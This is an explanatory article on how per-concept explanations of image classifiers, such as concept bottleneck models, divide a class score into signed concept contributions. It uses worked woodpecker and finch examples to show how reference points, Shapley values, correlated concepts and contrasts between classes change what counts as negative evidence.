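# Per-concept explanations of image classifications, and how to read their negative evidence

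## What is a per-concept explanation of an image classification?

A per-concept explanation of an image classification is a list of named visual properties, each with a signed number showing how much it raised or lowered the score of a class. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species. Most classifiers are neural networks whose internal numbers have no names, so those numbers give users little information about why a photograph was assigned to one species rather than another. Per-concept explanations come from classifiers that first compute scores for properties such as "a red head", or from methods that recover such properties from an ordinary network.

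*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. A classifier correctly assigned a photograph to the class "Red headed Woodpecker". The explanation was a bar chart of the properties that counted most, led by "a red head". The lack of "a rosy breast", marked NOT on the chart, also counted in favour of the woodpecker. A birder might reason in the same way to rule out a similar species, but it is harder to establish whether the number on the chart reflects similar reasoning.

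### Class scores and concepts

A classifier computes one number for each class, the class score (or logit), and predicts the class with the highest score. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a class = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

Suppose three species receive scores of 5, 3 and 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Scores of 6, 4 and 2 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Per-concept explanations normally divide up the class score rather than the probability, because only the score is a plain sum that splits into parts. As a result, a concept can add to the woodpecker's score and still make the woodpecker less probable, if it adds more to a rival's score.

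A concept is a visual property with a name or a recognisable pattern, for which the model computes a score. Many concepts are parts and colours of the object, but others describe surroundings or broader categories. For example, in the scene classifier of Oikarinen and colleagues, "a high elevation" and "lava" both count towards the class "Mountain".

### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design. A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first takes the image and outputs a score for every concept on a fixed list. The second computes the class scores from those concept scores alone. In the paper's bird classifier, the second stage is a single linear layer, which multiplies each concept score by a learned weight for the class and adds up the results. Someone who thinks the first stage has misjudged the wing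 colour can overwrite that score and run the second stage again. This shows how the model's output depends on its concept scores, but not what would happen if the bird had different wings.

The researchers trained the two stages in three ways: fitting the second stage to the true concept labels, fitting it to the first stage's imperfect outputs, or training both stages together. On birds, the first two methods misclassified about 24% of test images and joint training misclassified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training closes most of the gap because errors in the class prediction can reshape the concept scores, but the scores may then reflect more than the concepts they are named after.

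Koh and colleagues took their bird images from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a dataset that much of the work on concept explanations uses. It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each with yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker with no expertise in birds supplied each label, and the labels are noisy. For the same species, some workers marked the belly as red and others as "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", all of them got it. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112.

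The vote cleans up the data, but it also makes each label describe the species instead of the individual bird in the photograph. A crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch is still labeled "black wings". Females and young birds that look different from adult males also get the majority's labels. A model trained on this version of CUB has therefore learned from some photographs in which a concept labeled "present" isn't visible.

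### Scores without human labels

Labelling hundreds of attributes by hand is slow and expensive, and most image collections have no such labels. The usual substitute is CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) explains that CLIP places images and texts in the same vector space, so a program can measure how similar a picture is to a phrase. The similarity between a photograph and the words "a red head" then serves as the concept score.

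Raw similarities are hard to compare across concepts, so researchers usually normalise them. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the calculation as

c = (E_text · E_img − μ) ÷ σ

where E_text is CLIP's vector for the phrase, E_img is its vector for the image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarity over the training images. (Other models that match images with text can take CLIP's place.) Suppose "a red head" has an average similarity of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02. An image with a similarity of 0.24 gets a normalised concept score of +2, and an image at 0.19 gets −0.5. Zero means average for the training set.

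The Label-free model behind the woodpecker example uses CLIP as a teacher. Oikarinen and colleagues first asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class. For most datasets, they also asked what tends to appear around the class and which broader categories it belongs to. They deleted phrases that were too long, were too similar to a class name or another phrase, or matched few training images. Next, they trained a layer on top of an existing image network so that each output tracked CLIP's similarity between the image and one phrase, and they dropped the phrases this layer tracked poorly. Finally, they trained a sparse final layer with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. The bird version has 211 concepts and uses none of CUB's attribute labels. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against using the method in specialised fields such as medicine when human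 labels exist, because it works best where CLIP works well.

### One image or a whole class

A local explanation covers one prediction for one image, as in the woodpecker chart. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour, and for a linear final layer it can be the list of concept weights for a class. Oikarinen and colleagues drew these weights for two classes in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. The concept "citrus fruit" was strongly linked to both "Orange" and "Lemon", while orange colours raised the score for "Orange", and yellow colours and limes raised the score for "Lemon". Even a heavily weighted concept like "citrus fruit" adds almost nothing to a local explanation if the image's score for that concept is close to the reference value of zero.

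Papers differ in how they use "local" and "global". The 2022 paper on *ELUDE*, a method that describes a trained classifier in terms of labelled attributes, uses the words in the sense given here. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) uses "global" for concept scores that cover the whole picture and "local" for heatmaps that mark places within it. The woodpecker chart is global by that usage.

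### Built in or found afterwards

A concept bottleneck model is built to compute its class scores from concepts. Other methods look for concepts in a network that has already been trained. Network dissection compares the image regions where a single unit is active with regions that people have labelled "head" or "water". A concept activation vector is a direction in the network's internal space, found by training a simple classifier to separate images that contain the concept from images that do not. A probe is a similar classifier, trained to predict a property from a layer's activations.

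All of these methods may find something that the network does not use. Lee and colleagues note that a probe may pick up a mere correlation between the activations and the concept, since it is trained separately from the network. The concept may also be hard to find. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to read the bird attributes from an ordinary classifier, the average error was 9.3%, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for their bottleneck models.

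*Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) keeps the original network and still accounts for its whole class score. It rewrites the final layer's weights for each class as a weighted sum of concept directions plus a remainder. For one picture of a living room, "wall" supplied 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, while the remainder, which has no concept name, supplied 40.2%. Such a large remainder is a weakness, but the method does report its size.

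The Label-free model falls between the two approaches. It adds a concept layer on top of a trained network, which makes a new classifier. On CUB, the new classifier is right for 74.3% of images and the original for 76.7%, so the two must disagree on some birds. The woodpecker chart explains the new classifier's decision, not the original network's.

### Concept lists and heatmaps

The more familiar explanation of an image classification is a heatmap, which colours the regions of the picture that mattered most. Zhou and colleagues object that a heatmap does not show which concepts the network detected. If it highlights the woodpecker's head, the viewer can't tell whether the reason was the head's colour, its shape or the beak. A concept list names the concepts, but an ordinary one does not show where they are in the picture.

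The two formats also differ in how they treat things that are not in the picture. A heatmap assigns importance to pixels, so it can highlight the woodpecker's breast but cannot show that the missing rosy colour was what counted. A concept layer scores every concept on its list for every image. The bird model computes 211 scores and the ImageNet model 4,505, most of them for things that the picture does not contain. Any score with a non-zero weight in the final layer enters the class score, so absent properties can appear in the explanation.

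Some recent models give both a concept's name and its location in the image. Benou and Riklin Raviv draw a red circle around one spot in a training image, compute CLIP's similarity between the circled image and each concept phrase, and repeat this over a grid of spots. They use the resulting maps to train a layer that outputs a heatmap for each concept. The model then computes the class score from the pooled values of these heatmaps.

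### Faithful and plausible explanations

Zhou and colleagues say that an explanation should represent the network's operation faithfully and that people should be able to understand it. An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that the model performed, and plausible if it looks sensible to a human reader. It can have either property without the other.

Studies with human raters often measure plausibility. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of explanations for the same correct prediction and asked which was more reasonable. In about 64% of answers, the workers preferred the Label-free model's explanation to that of an ordinary network with automatically named units. They saw only an image and lists of words, and could not check what either model had computed.

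A bottleneck model can classify images well even when its concept names have nothing to do with the images. Tapli and colleagues replaced the names with random strings such as "yeoxs" and, in another test, with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet. If one linear layer turns image features into concept scores and a second turns concept scores into class scores, the two multiply out to a single linear layer, and training can make that layer a good classifier almost regardless of the names. A list of contributions from such a model would still add up to the class score, but the concept names would explain nothing. The Label-free model has this linear structure. As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues propose a non-linear step before the concept scores. The early bottleneck models, which trained a deep network to predict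 the concepts, already had one.

A reader therefore needs the sum to be faithful and the concept scores in it to measure what their names describe. Even a correct score can have the wrong basis. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly detects a lamp's shade, although its strongest evidence is on the stem.

### From 2018 to 2026

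Classifiers that use human-defined attributes are older than modern neural networks for images, which overtook them in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues returned to named concepts in 2018 to explain trained networks. They allowed only positive weights because they considered negated concepts harder to understand. *ELUDE* later allowed negative weights so that the attributes could account for more of the model. Concept bottleneck models followed in 2020 and automatically named concepts in 2023. The literature then grew quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works, including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Over 80% of the works deal with images alone.

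Some newer systems name their concepts last instead of first. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many rarely active patterns. These patterns form a large pool of unnamed candidate concepts. The method selects the candidates that best reproduce the output of an ordinary classifier, then names them. It can also stop early on an easy image, once a few concepts have made the prediction confident enough.

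Low accuracy is no longer the obvious objection to concept models, although their accuracy varies widely. In November 2026 Yan and colleagues compared twelve earlier concept models on CUB, all using the same underlying image network. Their accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 85.6%, with the Label-free model at 76.1%. A plain linear classifier on the same network, with no concepts, reached 84.4%, and Yan and colleagues' own model reached 86.0%. Their model learns from marked image regions where each concept should be found. Its final step uses a much older design, which normalises each concept score against the training set, multiplies it by a class weight and adds up the signed results.

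## How is a class score divided among concepts?

When a classifier's final layer is linear, the class score is already a sum, and a per-concept explanation lists its terms. For one image and one class,

class score = intercept + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

where k is the number of concepts, zⱼ is the image's normalised score for concept j, and wⱼ is the weight of that concept for the class. The intercept is a constant for each class. The product wⱼzⱼ is the contribution of concept j. The woodpecker chart of Oikarinen and colleagues plots the products with the largest absolute values. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, use the same product for a model that learns its concepts from the output of an object detector.

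The intercept and the contributions add up to the class score exactly, with no unnamed remainder like the one in the living-room example.

### A worked example

Take an invented model with three concepts, and a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker. The intercept for the woodpecker class is 0.1.

| Concept | Score | Training mean | Standard deviation | Normalised score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
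| Red head | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | +2.0 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Rosy breast | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −1.5 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Spotted wings | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.04 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The class score is 0.1 + 1.8 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 2.6. The red head adds the most to the woodpecker's score. The rosy breast also raises it, because its weight is negative and its score is below average, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. The wings look slightly more spotted than average, which lowers the class score by 0.2.

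An image with average scores on all three concepts would have normalised scores of zero, and its class score would equal the intercept, 0.1. Because the model is linear, 0.1 is also the average woodpecker score over the training images. The three contributions therefore add up to the difference between this photograph's score of 2.6 and that average.

### How training sets the weights

With 211 concepts and 200 species, the Label-free bird model has 42,200 possible weights. Unrestricted training would make nearly all of them nonzero, and a full explanation would need 211 bars. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a model without the restriction on ImageNet. For a photograph of a poodle, the chart showed ten concepts individually and combined the other 4,512 into a single bar. The ten concepts accounted for almost none of the class score of 25.29.

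The remedy is a sparse final layer, in which most weights are exactly zero. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, developed a fast way to train such layers on top of large networks. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × [α × Σ|w| + (1 − α) × ½ × Σw²]

The part after the plus sign is the elastic-net penalty. The number λ sets its strength, and α sets the balance between absolute values and squares. The absolute values make some weights exactly zero. After each update, the training program moves every weight towards zero by a fixed step and sets any weight smaller than the step to zero. With a step of 0.05, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.25 and a weight of 0.03 becomes 0. A concept keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the prediction error enough to offset this shrinkage. The squared term shrinks large weights more than small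 ones and seldom makes a weight exactly zero. It matters mostly when concepts are correlated.

Nobody knows in advance which λ gives a useful number of concepts, so Wong and colleagues try many. They start with a value so high that every weight is zero and only the intercept remains, then lower it in 100 steps and save the weights from each step. The designer then picks one of these sets of weights. For an ordinary ImageNet network, they cut the features per class from 2,048 to between 20 and 30, and accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

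They also tested whether people could follow the sparse layer. Crowdworkers saw pictures representing five features of a class, along with the weights, but not the class's name. They then guessed which of three images the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one. Random guessing would give 33%.

Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99 and chose λ to reach their target of 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Sparsity lowered the accuracy of their ImageNet model from 74.1% to 72.0% and of their scene classifier from 48.3% to 43.7%. It did not lower the bird model's accuracy, because without the penalty that model overfitted its small training set.

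Thirty concepts are still a lot to read. Srivastava and colleagues measure sparsity by the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = number of non-zero weights ÷ number of classes

They recommend an NEC of 5, so that a user can look at every concept behind a decision. They lower λ from its maximum until the NEC is close to 5, then delete the smallest weights to reach exactly 5. At this setting, the Label-free bird model classifies only 53.5% of images correctly, compared with 75.8% for their own model on the same underlying network. The loss of accuracy from short explanations therefore depends heavily on how the designers train the concept layer.

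The penalty is also why designers normalise the scores before this step. It penalises a weight of 0.9 more than a weight of 0.6, which makes sense only if both concepts use the same scale. In the woodpecker example, dividing each normalised weight by the standard deviation of its concept's scores gives raw-score weights of 18 for the red head, −30 for the rosy breast and −10 for the spotted wings. With these weights, the rosy breast would incur the largest penalty only because its scores vary so little between images.

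### The same model on raw scores

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weights but not the contributions. The red head scores 0.10 above its average, and 18 × 0.10 is again 1.8. Subtracting the mean does change the contributions, as a little algebra shows:

w × (s − μ) ÷ σ = (w ÷ σ) × s − (w ÷ σ) × μ

Here s is the raw concept score. The last term is the same for every image, so it can be added to the intercept. Doing this for all three concepts raises the intercept from 0.1 to 4.7, and each concept's contribution becomes its raw weight times its raw score.

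| Term | Normalised scores | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| Red head | +1.8 | 18 × 0.30 = +5.4 |
| Rosy breast | +0.9 | −30 × 0.17 = −5.1 |
| Spotted wings | −0.2 | −10 × 0.24 = −2.4 |
| Class score | 2.6 | 2.6 |

For any image, both versions give the same class score, so they are the same model. But the rosy breast supports the woodpecker on the first chart and is the strongest evidence against it on the second.

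Both charts are arithmetically correct. The first compares the photograph with an average image, which would have a rosier breast and a lower woodpecker score. The second compares it with an image whose similarity to "a rosy breast" is zero. Zero is ten standard deviations below the average, so probably no photograph in the collection comes near it.

The score that counts as zero contribution is the reference point. Any number can serve. If rⱼ is the reference point for concept j and vⱼ is its raw weight, then

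contribution of concept j = vⱼ × (sⱼ − rⱼ)

and the starting value is the class score of an image that sits at the reference point on every concept. Moving a reference point shifts a fixed amount between the concept and the starting value, and the total stays the same.

A concept's contribution has opposite signs under two reference points exactly when its score lies between them. The rosy breast's score of 0.17 is between 0 and 0.20, so its sign changes. The other two scores are above both of their reference points, so their signs stay the same. Comparing the image with a narrower group can also change the sign. Suppose woodpeckers have an average score of 0.16 for "a rosy breast". This bird's breast is slightly rosier than the average woodpecker's, and its contribution is −30 × 0.01 = −0.3.

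Some facts about the model hold for every reference point. Raising the rosy-breast score by 0.01 lowers the woodpecker's class score by 0.3. The difference between two images' contributions also stays the same. A second photograph with a rosy-breast score of 0.21 would have a contribution of −0.3 on the first chart and −6.3 on the second, which is 1.2 lower than the first photograph's contribution on each chart.

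### Reference points in published methods

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every additive method of this kind has a reference point, whether or not its designers state it. The common choices they list are all zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data, and special references such as a blurred copy of the image. Their survey covers input features such as pixels and leaves out concept bottleneck models, but the same algebra applies to concept scores. In a linear model, comparing an image with each training image in turn and averaging the results gives the same contributions as comparing it once with the mean.

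The Label-free model and VLG-CBM both use the training average, so changing the training set can change a concept's contribution. If a museum adds thousands of photographs of robins, the average rosy-breast score rises. The woodpecker's score of 0.17 is then further below average, and its contribution grows even if the museum doesn't change the raw weights.

BotCL, a 2023 system, discovers visual patterns by itself and gives each one an activation that cannot be negative. According to *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, a pattern's contribution to a class score is its activation times its weight, so the reference point is an activation of zero. This zero has a clearer meaning than a zero similarity in CLIP, because many patterns are inactive in a given image. BotCL can also redraw an image from its activations. When the researchers set one pattern's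 activation to zero in pictures of the digit 7, the redrawn digit looked like a 9.

The model in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) learns its reference point during training. It subtracts a learned threshold from each concept's normalised similarity and replaces any negative result with zero, so a concept below its threshold contributes nothing. This cut-off changes the class score, so the model is not equivalent to one without it. With a threshold of +1 for every concept in the woodpecker example, and the same weights and intercept, only the red head would exceed its threshold. It would contribute 0.9 × (2.0 − 1.0) = 0.9, and the class score would be 1.0 instead of 2.6.

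Older methods for explaining whole networks also use different reference points. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) compares two of them. In DeepLIFT, the user chooses a reference value that is typical and uninformative. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with all reference activations fixed at zero. A chart of contributions is therefore incomplete unless it states its reference point.

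### The link to Shapley values

The usual candidate for a general principle that would pick out the right reference point is the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings. Players join the team one at a time, and each receives the amount by which their joining raises the earnings. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of joining.

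In an explanation, the concepts are the players and the class score is the payout. The method also needs a value v(S) for every partial team S, meaning the class score to expect when only the concepts in S are known. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, prove what follows when the model is linear and the features are independent. Unknown concepts then stand at their averages:

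v(S) = intercept + sum of vᵢsᵢ over known concepts + sum of vᵢμᵢ over unknown concepts

When concept j joins, its average μⱼ gives way to its actual score sⱼ, and v(S) changes by vⱼ × (sⱼ − μⱼ). The change is the same whichever concepts have joined already, so the average over all orders is the same number:

Shapley value of concept j = vⱼ × (sⱼ − μⱼ)

This is the contribution on the Label-free chart. In the example, the expected score starts at 0.1. Learning about the red head raises it to 1.9, learning about the breast raises it to 2.8, and learning about the wings lowers it to 2.6. Each concept changes the score by the same amount in any order, though in a non-linear model the amount could depend on the order.

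Lundberg and Lee state the same formula and credit it to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They use the model's intercept as the starting value, which is correct only if the features average zero. For the raw version of the woodpecker model, their starting value would be 4.7, and the total would be 7.2 instead of 2.6. Aas and colleagues start from the average prediction, here 0.1, which gives the correct total.

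Shapley values are appealing because of a uniqueness theorem. They are the only division in which the parts add up to the total, players with equal effects get equal shares, a player with no effect gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game. But the theorem applies only after someone has chosen v(S). Sarpong and Commey describe another common choice, which sets every unknown feature to one fixed reference value. If that value is zero, the same derivation gives vⱼ × sⱼ, the raw-score contribution. The +0.9 and the −5.1 for the rosy breast are both Shapley values, but for different games, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

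### What correlated concepts change

Independence is a poor assumption for bird concepts, because some colours and markings regularly occur together and an automatically generated concept list contains many near-synonyms. When concepts are correlated, there are two ways to fill in the unknown scores, and they give different answers.

The interventional method keeps the known scores and takes the unknown ones from random training images, even if the combination is unrealistic. For a linear model, this always gives the formula above. The observational method takes the unknown scores from images that match the known ones, so a concept can receive credit for what its score indicates about other concepts.

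Suppose that the scores in the training images follow a normal distribution, that red heads and spotted wings have a correlation of 0.8, and that the rosy breast is independent of both. Someone who first learns that the spotted-wings score is +0.5 will expect a red-head score of +0.4. The wings lower the class score by 0.2, but the expected red head adds 0.36, so learning the spotted-wings score raises the expected class score by 0.16. Someone who already knows that the red-head score is +2.0 will expect a spotted-wings score of +1.6, which would lower the class score by 0.64. The actual wings lower it by only 0.2, so learning the spotted-wings score raises the expected class score by 0.44.

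The observational Shapley value of the spotted wings is the average of 0.16 and 0.44, which is +0.30. The red head gets +1.30 instead of +1.8. The total has not changed, but the spotted wings now count in favour of the woodpecker, even though their weight is negative and their score is above average.

Observational values can credit a concept that the model ignores. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and left out body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a non-zero observational value, because it correlates with features that the model uses. In a bird model with about 30 non-zero weights per class, any of the other 180 or so concepts could appear on a chart of observational values.

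Researchers disagree about which version is correct. Aas and colleagues treat the observational value as the true one and warn that ignoring dependence between features can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they ranked the features of loan applicants by Shapley value and set them to their averages one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This nearly follows from the definition, since a feature's interventional value in a linear model is the change in the prediction from setting that feature to its average.

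The other experiment used a sparse linear model trained to predict a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to informative genes that the model had dropped.

A user who asks why a classifier chose the woodpecker is asking about the classifier, which is a reason to prefer the interventional value. The main objection to that value is that it tests the model on impossible combinations of features. This objection is weak for a linear final layer, because the effect of one concept score does not depend on the others. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends interventional values for sparse models and observational values for models with highly correlated inputs. This rule of thumb is less helpful for concept bottleneck models, because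 they are often sparse and have highly correlated inputs.

Correlation between concepts still has an effect when the interventional value is chosen, because it also influences the weights. Suppose the concept list contains "a red head" and "a red crown", and their normalised scores are identical in every image. A weight of 0.9 on one of them gives the same class scores as a weight of 0.45 on each. The absolute-value part of the penalty is also the same, and only the squared part favours the even split. With α at 0.99, the two penalties differ by about 0.2%. If the scores are similar but not identical, a tiny advantage in prediction can give one concept most of the weight and remove the other from the chart.

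When Oikarinen and colleagues generated their ImageNet concepts a second time, the resulting model had nearly the same accuracy, 71.89% compared with an average of 71.95%. For the same photographs, however, the two models' charts showed partly different concepts, and concepts on both charts, such as "toiletries", had different contributions.

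## When does a concept count for or against a class?

The sign of a contribution depends on the signs of the normalised score and the weight. This gives four cases, each shown here with an example for the woodpecker class. Three examples come from the photograph in the worked example. The fourth, the hidden red head, comes from another photograph, in which a branch covers most of the bird's head.

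| Case | Example | Normalised score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present and expected | Red head | +2.0 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Present and unwelcome | Spotted wings | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Absent and expected | Red head, hidden | −1.0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Absent, and the absence is welcome | Rosy breast | −1.5 | −0.6 | +0.9 |

"Present" and "absent" are shorthand for scores above and below the reference point, which in this model is the training average. Because a red head has a positive weight for the woodpecker class, it counts for the class in a photograph where it is visible and against the class in a photograph of the same bird where it is hidden.

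Explanations outside image classification have the same four cases. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) quote a well-known medical illustration in which sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, while "no fatigue" counts against it because fatigue is expected with flu but absent in the patient.

*Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Denœux, 2018) interprets the signed terms of a linear classifier as pieces of evidence. A positive term supports the class, and a negative term supports its complement, meaning all the other classes taken together. In one example, a model based on data from 462 South African men uses age and LDL cholesterol to estimate whether a man has had a heart attack. An age above about 50 is evidence for a heart attack, and a lower age is evidence against it. For cholesterol, the dividing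 line is about 6.87.

A young man with very high cholesterol can get a probability close to 50% because his age and cholesterol are strong evidence in opposite directions. A man close to both dividing lines can get the same probability because he has hardly any evidence either way. Their lists of signed contributions are therefore very different.

Evidence for "all the other classes" does not favour any one of them. The −0.2 for spotted wings lowers the woodpecker's score without showing which other species it supports.

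### Why the woodpecker beat the house finch

Suppose the closest rival is the house finch, which often has a red head and a rosy breast. Its intercept is 0, and its weights are 0.7 for the red head, 0.8 for the rosy breast and 0.1 for spotted wings. The concept scores describe the photograph, so they are the same for both species.

| Term | Woodpecker | House finch | Woodpecker minus finch |
|---|---|---|---|
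| Intercept | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Red head | +1.8 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Rosy breast | +0.9 | −1.2 | +2.1 |
| Spotted wings | −0.2 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Class score | 2.6 | 0.25 | +2.35 |

The red head tops the woodpecker's list, but it raises the finch's score almost as much. The woodpecker gets most of its lead from the missing rosy breast. With an average red-head score, the woodpecker would still lead by 1.95. With an average rosy-breast score, it would lead by only 0.25, and a breast just 0.18 standard deviations rosier than average would tie the two scores.

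In general, the contribution of a concept to the contrast between class A and class B is

(weight for A − weight for B) × normalised score

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) notes that the scores of two classes depend only on the weights for those classes, so the other 198 species do not affect the comparison. The contrast also answers a question users often have. Someone who mistook the bird for a finch wants to know why it is a woodpecker rather than a finch, and a full list of its woodpecker-like features would be mostly irrelevant.

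Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply this idea to an ordinary ImageNet network. They split the network's activations for a class into ten unnamed visual patterns, then divide the difference between two class scores among these patterns. Their calculation reduces to the formula above when the final layer is linear and the reference point is zero. They also show how each pattern affects each of the two classes.

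In Visser and colleagues' main example, the network has to tell beagles from English foxhounds, which it often confuses. One of the ten beagle patterns strongly favoured the foxhound. A user who saw it on an ordinary list of important beagle patterns might have taken it as evidence for a beagle. Another pattern was very important for beagles in general but did little to separate the two breeds, because it raised both scores. When they compared beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses less often, more of the patterns clearly favoured the beagle.

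They then removed patterns in order of contrastive importance for 202 pairs of classes. Removing the top two changed the difference between the class scores more than removing two random patterns did. But the ten patterns reproduce the network's activations only approximately, and Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the numbers. The signs and ranking are more reliable.

A contrast can also reveal a questionable cue that both single-class explanations miss. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) found that a network's explanations for Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies were practically indistinguishable, with both consisting mostly of dog faces. They then extracted four patterns that favoured the malamute over the husky, and three of them showed grass.

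Pasting a patch of grass into 128 training images that the network had classified as huskies lowered the average probability of "husky" from 0.165 to 0.117 and raised that of "malamute" from 0.080 to 0.100. A black patch in the same place lowered both probabilities, to 0.143 and 0.071. The grass therefore did more than cover part of the image, although its effect was modest.

### The same predictions with different signs

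The contrast also avoids an ambiguity in a single class's list. Softmax leaves the weights partly undetermined, so the sign of a contribution in that list can depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights training produces.

Take one concept with normalised score z, and subtract the same number c from its weight in every class. Every class score then changes by −cz. The new probability of a class is

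exp(score − cz) ÷ sum of exp(score − cz) over all classes

Since exp(score − cz) equals exp(score) × exp(−cz), the factor exp(−cz) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum. It cancels, leaving the original probability. This holds for any image and any c, so no amount of training data could determine which set of weights is right.

Subtracting 1.0 from the red-head weights turns the woodpecker's 0.9 into −0.1 and the finch's 0.7 into −0.3. The red head's contribution changes from +1.8 to −0.2 for the woodpecker and from +1.4 to −0.6 for the finch. The explanation now lists a bird's conspicuous red head as evidence against "Red headed Woodpecker", although the model makes exactly the same predictions. The difference between the red head's contributions to the two species is still −0.2 − (−0.6) = +0.4.

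In practice, the penalty on large weights settles the choice. For the squared penalty, the best c is the value that minimises

sum of (weight − c)² over all classes

This value is the average weight, so the squared penalty favours the version in which each concept's weights average zero across the classes. Denœux gets the same centring by choosing the equivalent version with the smallest sum of squared evidence over the training data. Without any penalty, plain gradient descent leaves the average weight at its initial value, because each update changes a concept's weights by amounts that sum to zero across the classes. The sign could then depend on random starting values.

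If the woodpecker and the finch were the only classes, centring would change their red-head weights to +0.1 and −0.1 and their rosy-breast weights to −0.7 and +0.7. The missing rosy breast would then move to the top of the woodpecker's list, with +1.05 compared with +0.2 for the red head.

The absolute-value penalty, which dominates in the Label-free model, favours a median of zero instead. Each species in that model has about 30 non-zero weights out of 211, so a typical concept has a non-zero weight for about 28 of the 200 species. Subtracting 1.0 from all its weights would turn 172 zeros into −1.0, which would add 172 to the sum of absolute values, while the changes to the other 28 weights could reduce the sum by at most 28. In such a model, a positive weight means roughly that the concept counts for the species relative to most others, for which its weight is zero. This convention is sensible,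 but it depends on which classes are in the dataset. If every bird in the dataset had a red head, the concept "red head" would be unlikely to get a large positive weight for any species.

This convention does not affect contrasts, because subtracting one class's weight from another's removes c, but contrasts still depend on the reference point. With raw scores, the rosy breast contributes −5.1 to the woodpecker and +6.8 to the finch, a difference of −11.9 instead of +2.1.

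### Explaining the probability

Explaining a class's probability instead of its score also takes the competing classes into account. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplements a method that does this for heatmaps by tracing the prediction back from the softmax output. The review finds that this ties the explanation more closely to the prediction and shows why the network predicted one class rather than the others.

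For a linear final layer, the reason is easy to see. A small increase in a concept's score changes the logarithm of a class's probability at the rate

weight for the class − average weight over all classes, weighted by their probabilities

Subtracting c from every weight changes both terms equally, so the result stays the same. If the woodpecker and the finch are the only classes considered, their probabilities are about 91% and 9%. The rate is +0.02 for the red head and −0.12 for the rosy breast, the same one-to-seven ratio as in the contrast. The drawback is that these rates change with the probabilities and shrink when the model is confident.

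*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) measures how each concept contributes to the class probability in a trained network. For each concept, the method finds the internal channels that matter most for detecting it and masks them one at a time by setting them to an average value. The concept's contribution is positive if the class probability falls and negative if it rises.

Kuroki and Yamasaki used the method to examine why a network had classified a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue songbird, as a goldfinch. The concept "yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". When they masked the yellow regions of the photograph, the network classified the bird correctly.

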